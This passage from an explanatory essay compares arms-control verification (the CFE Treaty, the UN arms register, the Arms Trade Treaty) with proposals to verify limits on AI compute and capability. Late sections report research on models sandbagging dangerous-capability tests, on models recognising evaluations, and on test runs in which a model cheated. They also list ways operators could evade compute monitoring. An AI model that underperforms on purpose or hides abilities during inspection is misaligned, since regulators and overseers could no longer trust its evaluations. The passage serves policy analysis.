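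The other states could legally have taken the harsher measures that Iklé recommended. Many had fallen far below their ceilings as they cut their defence budgets after the Cold War, so they could have bought or kept thousands of tanks without breaching the limits. But they did not want to pay for tanks in 2007, and Moscow could see that. They also had no higher authority to appeal to. Roberts hoped that the major powers on the UN Security Council would come to enforce arms control treaties if they decided that they had enough at stake, but Russia is one of those powers and has a veto.

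Until 2007, inspections and data exchanges still worked, and the parties' difficulty with Russia was almost entirely in agreeing how to respond. After that, they also lost the means of checking Russian compliance. In a January 2014 report, the State Department concluded that Russia was over the limits on active units, both overall and on the flanks. By then no CFE inspector had visited a Russian unit for six years, so the finding must have rested on intelligence and whatever Russia disclosed under the Vienna Document. It may well have been correct, but smaller states without satellites had to rely on the American assessment.

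Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 left no reason to pretend that the treaty might revive. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend their participation for as long as necessary. They did not withdraw, so the treaty still formally exists. However, its ceilings no longer restrain any NATO member, and nobody may inspect the Russian army, which the ceilings were chiefly meant to limit.

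## Can a register of arms transfers reveal what a treaty's declarations miss?

Under the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, a state that gives tanks away is asked to name the recipient, which the CFE Treaty never required. The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, the year after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and governments filed their first reports in 1993, covering 1992. The Register is meant to build confidence through openness and to give early warning of a dangerous build-up, but it has no ceilings or inspectors.

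### What governments report

The UN asks every member state to report by 31 May each year how many weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and which countries it traded with. UNODA, the UN disarmament office that runs the Register, lists seven main categories. Five resemble those of the CFE Treaty, and the other two are warships and missiles with their launchers. Small arms such as rifles are an additional category, which states are less strongly urged to report. A state that traded nothing can send a "nil" report.

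Reporting is voluntary. States may add their total holdings and the weapons they bought from their own factories, but few do. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, counted only four states that supplied production figures that year. The Register therefore covers imports and exports but usually lacks the other terms in the stock-flow balance.

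Anthony points out that the Register has no procedure for verifying what states submit. Russia's foreign ministry, for example, compiled its return from figures supplied by the defence ministry, the state arms trader and other bodies, and could not check them independently. UNODA has nevertheless described the paired reports of exporters and importers as "a built-in verification mechanism", in a 2022 text quoted in *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library*. That is true only if someone compares the reports and asks the governments about the gaps, and the Register requires no one to do either.

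### Two accounts of one delivery

A mirror comparison sets the exporter's report of a transfer beside the importer's, and can reveal information that one side wanted to withhold. For 2017, Australia reported importing missiles or launchers from the United States but gave their number as "Not declared". The United States reported four.

More often the two accounts simply disagree, and there are many innocent reasons for that:

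- Governments classify items differently. Ireland once listed six machine guns under battle tanks.
- They count a delivery at different moments. The United States handed several F-16 fighters over to Iraq in 2014, but the aircraft did not fly to Iraq until 2015.
- They disagree about what a transfer is. The United States leaves out weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them, while the borrower often reports them as imports.
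- Second-hand goods cross borders for other purposes. Slovakia reported sending armoured vehicles to Egypt and Czechia that had apparently only come in for overhaul, and Britain reports old aircraft sold to museums.
- Some weapons arrive as kits. The buyer may count the assembled tank as its own production.
- Some figures are not counts of deliveries at all. Britain reported eight Typhoon aircraft exported in 2014, while the manufacturer said it had delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government had used an annual average based on export licences valid for several years.

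Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, measured how often the accounts agree. He worked with "lines", which are single entries in a national report, such as 23 tanks sent to Czechia.

| Reports for 2017 | Exporters | Importers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All lines | 306 | 83 |
| Lines that the other side's report should confirm | 81 | 53 |
| Lines that matched | 20 | 20 |
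| Lines that did not match | 61 | 33 |

Only a quarter of the checkable export lines had a counterpart, even though Wezeman accepted differences of up to 25 per cent in the number of weapons. An earlier check by SIPRI (2015) gave a similar result. It covered 50 cases where both governments had filed a report. Their figures matched exactly in five cases and differed in six, and in the other 39 only one government reported the transfer.

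A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since most governments that report have at least one. Mismatches are stronger evidence when they are large, recur for the same pair of countries, and involve weapons that are hard to misclassify.

The larger problem in 2017 was that most lines had nothing to be compared with. Half of the export lines covered transfers to countries that filed no report. Exporters reported 191 tanks within the Register's definitions and importers reported 21, of which 20 matched. Exporters named 86 states as recipients, but only 33 of those states had reported, and 15 of the 33 had declared no imports. The differences listed above probably explain some of those 15 nil reports. Still, a nil report is more useful to an investigator than no report, because an exporter's figure can contradict it.

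### Armenia's tanks and Russia's returns

Anthony used the Register to measure the Russian deliveries to Armenia against Russia's arms exports as a whole. He divided the quantities in the newspaper summary of General Rokhlin's disclosure by Russia's total reported exports.

| Category | Russian exports reported to the Register | Alleged deliveries to Armenia, 1993–96 | Deliveries as a percentage of reported exports |
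| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle tanks | 130 | 74 | 57% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 998 | 54 | 5% |
| Large-calibre artillery | 353 | 90 | 25% |
| Missiles and launchers | 436 | 40 | 9% |

The figure of 74 tanks is probably a mistake for 84, which would raise the first percentage to 65. The 40 items in the last row are presumably the Scud launchers and their missiles, so here the Register covered more than the CFE Treaty did.

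The percentages compare alleged deliveries with Russia's reported exports, not its total exports. If Russia had reported none of the 74 tanks, its true total would have been 204, and the Register's figure would have been 36 per cent too low. For armoured vehicles, the figure would have been about 5 per cent too low, an error that would have been easy to miss.

Anthony cautions that this does not prove Russia's returns false. Some of the weapons may have arrived in 1996, and Russia had not yet filed its return for that year when he made the comparison, so the reported exports in the table may cover a shorter period than the deliveries. The Register also does not define a transfer in detail and leaves states some discretion, so Russia may have decided that a handover from its garrisons in the Caucasus did not count.

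The second explanation is legally convenient, but it would not have reassured Azerbaijan, because tanks that change hands inside Armenia are as dangerous to a neighbour as tanks that arrive by ship. If a register lets the supplier omit such transfers, it can be formally accurate and still miss the build-up it was meant to reveal.

### When neither side reports

In 2017 Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus. The delivery was public knowledge by the middle of the year, and the tanks took part in an exercise a few months later. Neither government reported them to the Register or to the OSCE, whose members exchange the same kind of data. Wezeman says the reasons for such omissions are unknown and could include a mistake or an agreement between the two governments. Secrecy seems an unlikely motive, since the tanks had already appeared in public. Britain and Ireland had even less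 reason for secrecy, yet both failed to report an armed patrol ship delivered to Ireland in 2014.

A mirror comparison cannot find any of these weapons, because two reports that omit the same delivery still match. Analysts knew about the tanks and the ship only from other sources. Armenia's reports to its CFE partners showed no Russian deliveries after 1993. If Armenia and Russia also left those deliveries out of the Register, comparing their entries would have shown no discrepancy.

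It is tempting to estimate the number of doubly missing transfers with the method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to Wezeman's figures, with the exporters' reports as one catch and the importers' as the other, it gives:

estimated transfers = 81 × 53 / 20 ≈ 215

The two sets of reports contain 114 different entries between them (81 + 53 − 20), so about 100 transfers would be missing from both. This estimate is unreliable. Many of the unmatched entries probably describe the same delivery in different ways, which raises the estimate. The method also assumes that each side omits transfers independently. Carelessness rarely leads both governments to omit the same delivery, but governments that want to keep a transfer secret will agree to omit it, which lowers the estimate.

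### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, turned much the same request into a legal duty. Each party must report its arms exports and imports, including small arms, every year. The reporting article also lets states leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information" (quoted in Stohl and Bramlett 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*). A state may report the transfers it authorised instead of those that took place, which is another reason honest reports may not match. If an exporter licenses 40 vehicles and ships 25, the exporter can truthfully report 40 and the importer 25.

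States can also restrict a report to the treaty's secretariat and the other parties. Of the 72 states that had reported on 2024 by October 2025, 22 restricted theirs, including China, Brazil and Nigeria. The share of these confidential reports rose from 7 per cent for 2015 to 34 per cent for 2020 and has since stayed at around 30 per cent. Other parties can still use a confidential report for a mirror comparison, but researchers, journalists and states outside the treaty cannot.

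Public reports also have gaps. Fifteen of the 50 states that reported publicly on 2024 said they had withheld information. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine, and the Netherlands did not give the number of F-16s it had sent there. Both had a military reason, since the information could have helped Russia. But such omissions make the reports least complete for transfers to a country at war, where the numbers matter most.

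The treaty would not have helped with the deliveries to Armenia even if it had existed then, because Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan are not parties to it. The United States is not a party either.

### How many states still report

Participation in the Register peaked in 2001 at about 125 reports and then fell steeply. Wezeman found only 45 reports for 2016 and 48 for 2017, of which 36 came from Europe and one each from Africa and the Middle East. UNODA (2026) gives higher figures, with 71 states submitting reports in 2024 and 75 in 2025.

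Some of the apparent slump in reporting was due to late reports. In September 2022 the online database held 41 reports for 2021. By August 2026 it held at least 62 for that year, according to *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat (Nijs, 2026). But 68 states had already reported on 2025 by that August, so reporting has also recovered since 2022.

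Most of the decline came from states that had little to report. Nil reports made up 59 per cent of submissions in 2000–2003 and 10 per cent for 2020. About 50 states therefore declared actual transfers at the 2001 peak. If the 2020 share also held for the 41 early reports on 2021, about 37 of them declared transfers, a much smaller fall than in total reports. Holtom and colleagues cite a UN expert group's explanations for the decline: ministries lacked staff to collect the data, governments saw little connection with priorities such as terrorism and organised crime, and reporting duties had multiplied. The UN office also had few resources to follow up with governments.

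A tick-box probably explains much of the recovery in reporting to the UN Register. Since 2021, parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have been able to let the treaty's secretariat pass their annual reports on to the UN, so one document can serve for both. By late August 2026, 70 parties had submitted treaty reports covering 2025, and 41 of them had agreed to this. The arrangement saves work and brings more countries into the Register, but when a state submits the same figures to both, the Register provides no second source for checking its treaty report.

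Reporting under the treaty itself has weakened as membership has grown. The 70 reports were 61 per cent of the 115 due. Only 41 per cent of those due arrived on time, and 30 per cent of the 70 were confidential. Including late reports, the reporting rate has reached 87 per cent for 2015 but only 69 per cent for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett found that 23 parties had never filed a required report, and that 17 of these were among the world's least developed countries or small island states. For those 17, lack of staff is a more plausible explanation than a wish to conceal arms transfers.

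Low participation matters less for exports than the totals suggest. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly regularly. Nine of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 had reported on 2017, compared with three of the ten largest importers. But the estimate depends on exporters reporting honestly. When the importer doesn't report, the Register contains only the exporter's account of a transfer, which is unverified in much the same way as a CFE declaration before an inspection.

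### Checks after delivery and captured weapons

An exporter can inspect the arms it has sold. The United States does this through Golden Sentry for sales between governments and Blue Lantern for commercial sales. For the most sensitive items, officials visit the buyer's depot and compare serial numbers with the delivery records. CFE inspectors had no serial numbers to check against, because the declarations did not include them.

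These checks are good at finding a buyer who has resold weapons or lost them. They depend on the buyer's consent, usually given in the sales contract, and on a seller willing to embarrass a customer. They don't help when the supplier is hiding the transfer. If Russia wanted to keep its deliveries to Armenia secret, it had no reason to send officials to verify and record them.

Tracing starts with a captured or seized weapon. Investigators record its markings and serial number, and ask the manufacturer or its government who first bought it. They then ask each owner in turn who bought it next, until the records stop or someone refuses to answer. UN members agreed in 2005 to mark small arms and help one another trace them, though the agreement is not legally binding. Larger weapons also carry serial numbers.

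Tracing can expose a transfer that both governments left out of their reports, because the weapon is evidence that neither controls. But it works only after the weapon is found, often during a war that earlier warning might have helped to prevent. A few captured rifles are also weak evidence of how many others crossed the same border. The decisive records for a Soviet-built tank are likely to be in Moscow, so in a case like Armenia's, investigators would have had to ask the suspected supplier for them.

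Physical evidence and the Register can work well together. Holtom and colleagues describe a case from 2008 in which pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya. Ukraine had recently reported to the Register that it had delivered tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. Journalists and arms specialists working with the UN found that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Ukraine's public entry named Kenya as the buyer, so Kenyans could ask their own government where the tanks were. The example is a good one, though Holtom has advised the expert groups that review the Register and might be expected to choose a favourable case. It depended on one government reporting the official sale and on the chance seizure of a ship.

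### Estimates that do not depend on the two governments

SIPRI keeps its own database of transfers, drawn from open sources such as company statements, official documents and the press. It can include a delivery that neither government reported to the register, if someone mentioned it in public. Wezeman could list up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 helicopters that Russia sent to Egypt in 2017 but left out of its return, because the Russian president's office had reported the deliveries publicly.

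SIPRI compares transfers of different weapons by multiplying the number of each type delivered by a standard value for that type. Anthony explains that this value comes from the average unit cost where it is known, and otherwise from a comparison with similar weapons. The result measures the volume of arms transferred rather than the money paid. A tank given away counts as much as one sold, so the method suits a case like Armenia's, where the recipient paid nothing.

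The database also has gaps. According to *Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018), it leaves out most small arms, artillery below 100 millimetres and ammunition. Fleurant, writing as a member of the SIPRI team, adds that the estimates get worse when governments report less, and that reports from the same government are sometimes inconsistent. The database is therefore only partly independent of official reporting, and it will also miss any delivery that leaves no public trace.

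Statisticians have tried to get round gaps in the records by estimating which transfers one would expect to see. *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (2019) describes a model that predicts trade between pairs of countries from factors such as the distance between them, then picks out pairs whose recorded trade is far from the prediction. Russia and Cyprus, for example, traded large quantities of civilian firearms but had almost no documented transfers of military small arms. According to the paper, the model allows no definite statements about hidden transfers, because an unusual pair may have a history that the model does not include. An investigator could use the list of unusual pairs to decide which countries to ask about first.

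## What would a limit on declared computing power or declared capability for AI take from these treaties?

At the end of November 2026, no binding international limit on the computing power or capability of AI was in force. Some governments require developers to report large training runs, and researchers have worked out in some detail how states could verify a ceiling if they agreed on one. Much of this research borrows from arms control, though more from the nuclear treaties than from the CFE Treaty.

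A developer trains an AI model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of that work is the number of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

### What developers already report

The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. Crossing the threshold is allowed but triggers these duties, much as a 10 per cent change in a regiment's holdings obliged a state to send a notice under the CFE Treaty. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate of the operations accurate to within 30 per cent, a margin larger than the percentage by which the *Bismarck* exceeded the weight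 Germany declared.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems made only for military or national security purposes, much as the Soviet Union tried to exclude its navy's tanks from the CFE count. A limit between rival states would achieve little if it exempted their armed forces, so the act is a poor template in this respect.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish how they assess catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

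Developers also declare dangerous capabilities under policies they wrote themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Outside testers sometimes take part, but the company defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result.

There is less between governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that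 it was not yet working.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because they have no verification or enforcement. That makes them closer to the Vienna Document than to the CFE Treaty.

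### Who would declare what, and who would check

Three papers lay out most of the ideas that later proposals use. The first was *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), followed by *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme.

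| Proposal | What is declared | Who checks | Test of correctness | Test of completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker | Data centres and their chips | Inspectors, as in nuclear treaties | Inspect chips and the monitoring features built into them | Track new chips; look for undeclared sites |
| Wasil and colleagues | Chip inventories and the purposes they serve | National or international inspectors | Compare chip identifiers, activity logs and training records with the declaration | Satellites, energy use, customs and financial data, whistleblowers |
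| Baker and colleagues | Ownership and use of large clusters, including models, data and code | Another government or a third party | Repeat parts of the declared work and compare results | Account for all work in known data centres; search for hidden ones |

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures. But an earlier non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. CFE inspections were also weak at finding what had not been declared.

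He concludes that, with preparation, AI verification would be no harder than what states managed with nuclear weapons. States would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and build a modest first system that they can expand quickly. His argument assumes that dangerous training needs thousands of highly specialised chips. He concedes that states will probably spend less on verification while AI security remains a low priority.

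The nuclear precedent may be too encouraging. A state without nuclear weapons violates its obligations by building even one, whereas a state under a chip ceiling would lawfully own many chips, as CFE parties owned tanks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, about a hundred times the number of pieces of military equipment the two alliances declared in 1990.

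Wasil and colleagues list ten methods and a way to evade each. For instance, an owner could doctor a data centre's logs or spread its chips over several smaller sites. The most reliable methods need features built into the chips, which the chips already in circulation lack. Wasil and colleagues count on the strengths of one method to cover the weaknesses of another, but they do not estimate how often that would happen.

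Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims to verify: the declared work took place, it followed the rules, the declared data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden clusters. A cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected. If checks on three of the claims each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time and checks on the fourth catch 20 per cent, the regime would catch such a cheat about 20 per cent of the time.

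For these claims they propose six "layers", each meant to work without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The staff-based layers could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until much more research is done. They cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

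Much of the work from 2026 concerns declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they deal more with what happens inside monitored facilities than with finding unmonitored ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper explicitly excludes undeclared clusters.

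### From a tank to a chip

| Element | Ceiling on tanks | Ceiling on computing power | Ceiling on capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One tank | One chip, or one operation | A score on a set of tasks |
| Definition | Weight, gun, tracks, named types | Chip performance; stages of training that count | Choice of tasks and scoring rule |
| Exemptions | Factories, research, museums, exports and others | Consumer hardware, small clusters | Perhaps unreleased or military models |
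| Sites | Barracks, depots, airfields | Data centres | No fixed site, because a model is a file |
| Inspection | A count lasting up to 48 hours | A chip count, plus checks on use | A repeat of the tests |
| Main secret | How forces are organised | Models, data and algorithms | How the model works and what it can do |

A limit on chips, or on the operations they can perform per second, resembles a tank ceiling. The chips are still there when an inspector arrives. Training computation is different because it is an amount of work already done, and the hall looks the same afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula with which cloud companies could report each customer's total to the American government:

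computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose that Arvenia, the invented state from earlier, has 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, these average 40 per cent of their peak, a figure known as utilisation. A 30-day run would take 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold of 10²⁵. If Arvenia declared a utilisation of 35 per cent, the total would fall to 0.91 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. An inspector could confirm the number of chips and perhaps the dates, but would need logs or sensors to dispute the utilisation.

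The proposed limits also differ from one another far more than the ceilings discussed in Vienna did. The table shows how long Arvenia's 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in a draft international agreement of 2025 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU reporting duty; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days |
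| 10²⁶ | California's reporting duty | 289 days |
| 10²⁷ | Bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 7.9 years |

The draft in the first row, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten, who collected the proposed bans, report that it also sets a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of a finished model. Without this second limit, a developer could stop just below the first and call any later training an adjustment.

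Chips, like tanks, can be designed to fall just outside a legal definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above certain levels of computing performance and connection speed. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with its connection speed reduced to below the limit. The United States had to rewrite the rule a year later.

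Exemptions from an AI limit would bring familiar problems too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, under what it calls Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan leaves consumer hardware unregulated because a state would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers to misuse it, and could not assemble them secretly. If production were on course to double, the parties might have to redesign consumer chips or cap them. This exemption is better than the CFE Treaty's open-ended ones for manufacture and research because the plan specifies in advance how much growth would end it.

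Inspection under the AI proposals would rely mainly on measures that the CFE negotiators left out. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. Unlike the CFE declarations, a registry could identify individual items, and it would supply the production figures needed for a stock-flow balance. Chips are easier to register than conventional weapons because they come from very few factories.

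Secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than they were in tank inspections. A CFE inspector might learn how a regiment was organised, but a trained model is a file, and an inspector who copied it would have the thing that the treaty limits. Baker and colleagues would therefore run the inspecting side's tests inside secure hardware that releases little more than a pass or a fail, though they expect current versions of such hardware to be hackable. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

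### The same chip, for anyone and for anything

The CFE Treaty did not count tanks beyond the Urals, but distance gave its parties some protection because those tanks would have taken weeks to bring back. A chip in Malaysia is as useful to a developer in Beijing or California as one next door, so a limit on chips within a country's borders would not limit what the country could compute. Every state with large data centres would have to join, or at least report the foreign customers of those centres.

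Reports from cloud companies can also miss a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several providers or jurisdictions. A developer could rent 4 × 10²⁴ operations from each of five companies, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. The total would be twice the European threshold, but each company would see less than half the threshold. Detecting the run would depend on somebody adding up the companies' reports, a weakness the arms transfer registers shared.

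A chip's use can change faster than any vehicle's. Converting a Soviet MT-LB from troop carrier to gun tractor required a workshop, but a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model in seconds, with no visible change.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) suggests that sensors could detect the switch from permitted work to training. Kimpson measured the electric current that one chip drew and built a detector using only readings from permitted work. Over a day of testing, the detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

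The result is promising for a single chip running a small model. At the same false alarm rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adapts his methods to the detector. Like the Vienna troop talks, the method depends on an agreed baseline. If an operator spoils the original recording of permitted work, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

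### A fixed ceiling that loosens by itself

Armies could replace old tanks with better ones under the CFE ceilings, but slowly enough for the ceilings to keep their meaning for decades. For AI, better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation every year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a fixed limit C allows as much after t years as this limit would have allowed at the start:

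effective limit = C × gᵗ

If efficiency triples each year, it grows by a factor of 3² = 9 in two years. A developer limited to 10²⁵ operations could then build what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty was signed.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a gain of about 1.7 times a year for image recognition. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Its plausible range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

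| Yearly gain | Factor after two years | Factor after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5.3 | 28 | about 4,100 |

Even the slowest rate for language models would make a five-year-old limit nearly meaningless. But developers may not all gain equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the gain to improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and found that small models had improved far more slowly. Developers below a low ceiling might therefore gain less than the table shows.

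The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. At threefold annual growth, 10²⁵ would have to become about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4 × 10²² after five. Under CFE rules each reduction would have needed consensus, so a party that had just invested in a larger data centre could have vetoed it. The treaty would therefore have to set out the reductions from the start, like the deadlines for destroying tanks. The European Commission has an easier task, since the AI Act lets it adjust the threshold itself when algorithms improve. But a lower limit also covers smaller facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as that happens.

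Another remedy is to restrict research into better algorithms, as the draft agreement of 2025 would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might verify such a restriction. They could monitor the chips that researchers need to test their ideas, and the few people who can at present advance the frontier. However, the paper also predicts that AI systems will take over much of the work, which would make the number of experts a poor guide to how much research is under way.

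Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given amount of computation or level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to estimate that time by modelling a pause in which two countries stop training more capable models but keep acquiring chips. A comparable CFE Treaty would have let states keep building tanks as long as they did not use them. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that breaks it can advance.

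In his example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years into the pause. The other side then has less time to respond, so only closer, more expensive monitoring can deter a breach. On his assumptions, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, still short of the five years Plan A's pause is meant to last. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

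Gan's figures in months are not forecasts, because they come from an illustrative model in which computing power doubles every six months and the gains to each country are assumed. The mechanism is more convincing than the timing. It makes slow responses more harmful, whereas CFE parties could mostly tolerate them. Azerbaijan's surplus tanks, for example, did not become more dangerous each month while the Joint Consultative Group discussed them.

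### Declaring what a model can do

A dangerous model would exceed a limit on capability even if better algorithms let developers train it with very little computation. But capability has no natural unit in which to measure it.

One of the best-known measures of AI capability is the time horizon used by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours if runs in which the model had cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

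If a treaty set a limit of 40 hours, the developer would be well within it under one scoring rule and at almost seven times the limit under another. The two alliances in Vienna fell out over a much smaller gap, of about a fifth, in the number of Eastern soldiers.

A model that gets round the rules of a test could reasonably be scored as failing, because it has not shown that it can do the task, or as passing, because finding the way round may itself be the ability that worries other governments. Negotiators would have to settle this in advance, as they settled the weight of a tank. They would also have to agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use and the time it gets, since all of these can change the score. Even if the model stays the same, its score can become outdated when somebody finds a better way of using it.

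Inspectors could repeat an agreed test to check whether the declaration was correct for a declared model. They still would not know whether the declaration was complete, since the developer might have a stronger model that it never declared, and testing the products on sale would not reveal it.

Unlike a tank, an AI model may also behave differently when it is inspected. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers could get models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people. A model that can both recognize a test and underperform on it might score low in an inspection and perform fully afterwards, whether or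 not its developer intended this.

More inspections would not help if a model recognised every test and hid the ability each time, just as they would not help against a hiding method that works at every base. Inspectors could disguise their tests as ordinary work, study the model's internal processes or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The last two require the access that developers are most reluctant to give.

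Voluntary declarations made so far are weak evidence of how honest declarations would be under a ceiling. Developers now have commercial reasons to publish high scores on most tests, but a limit would give them a reason to report low ones.

### For and against counting computation

The strongest argument for a limit on computation is that it is easier to verify than the alternatives. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure, and that data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Advanced chips are easier to track because they are specialised, come from a few suppliers and fill large buildings. An authority can also estimate the computation before training starts, but it can test a capability only once the model exists.

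NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence policy institute, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. It describes the rivalry as industrial competition over inputs, and suggests that China would gain most from slowing everyone else down. War on the Rocks is less hostile but reaches a similar view on arms control, arguing that cheating would be hard to detect, that states would not want to disclose what they have, and that uncertainty about AI's military value makes governments reluctant to accept any constraint.

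The objection that AI has many uses does not by itself rule out verification. The treaty dealt, sometimes poorly, with vehicles that could carry troops or tow guns. If the competition is over inputs such as chips, it makes sense to count them. The objection is much stronger against a permanent ceiling, which would restrict ordinary research and commerce while its connection to danger weakened every year. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that a limit on computing operations may not capture the harm it is meant to prevent.

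A reporting threshold is less affected by these problems. If it is somewhat too low, some harmless models get tested, and if a developer misses it by 10 per cent, no military balance changes. The amount of computation could determine which models need examination, and test results could determine what happens to them. This approach still depends on honest reports and on tests that the models do not detect as tests.

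A binding ceiling looks unlikely soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and in November Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In Baker's history, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so the reporting laws may be useful in the meantime as a starting point. But those laws apply to companies that sell models, and extending them to governments and their armed forces would be a far larger step than lowering a threshold.

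## How would undeclared AI chips be found?
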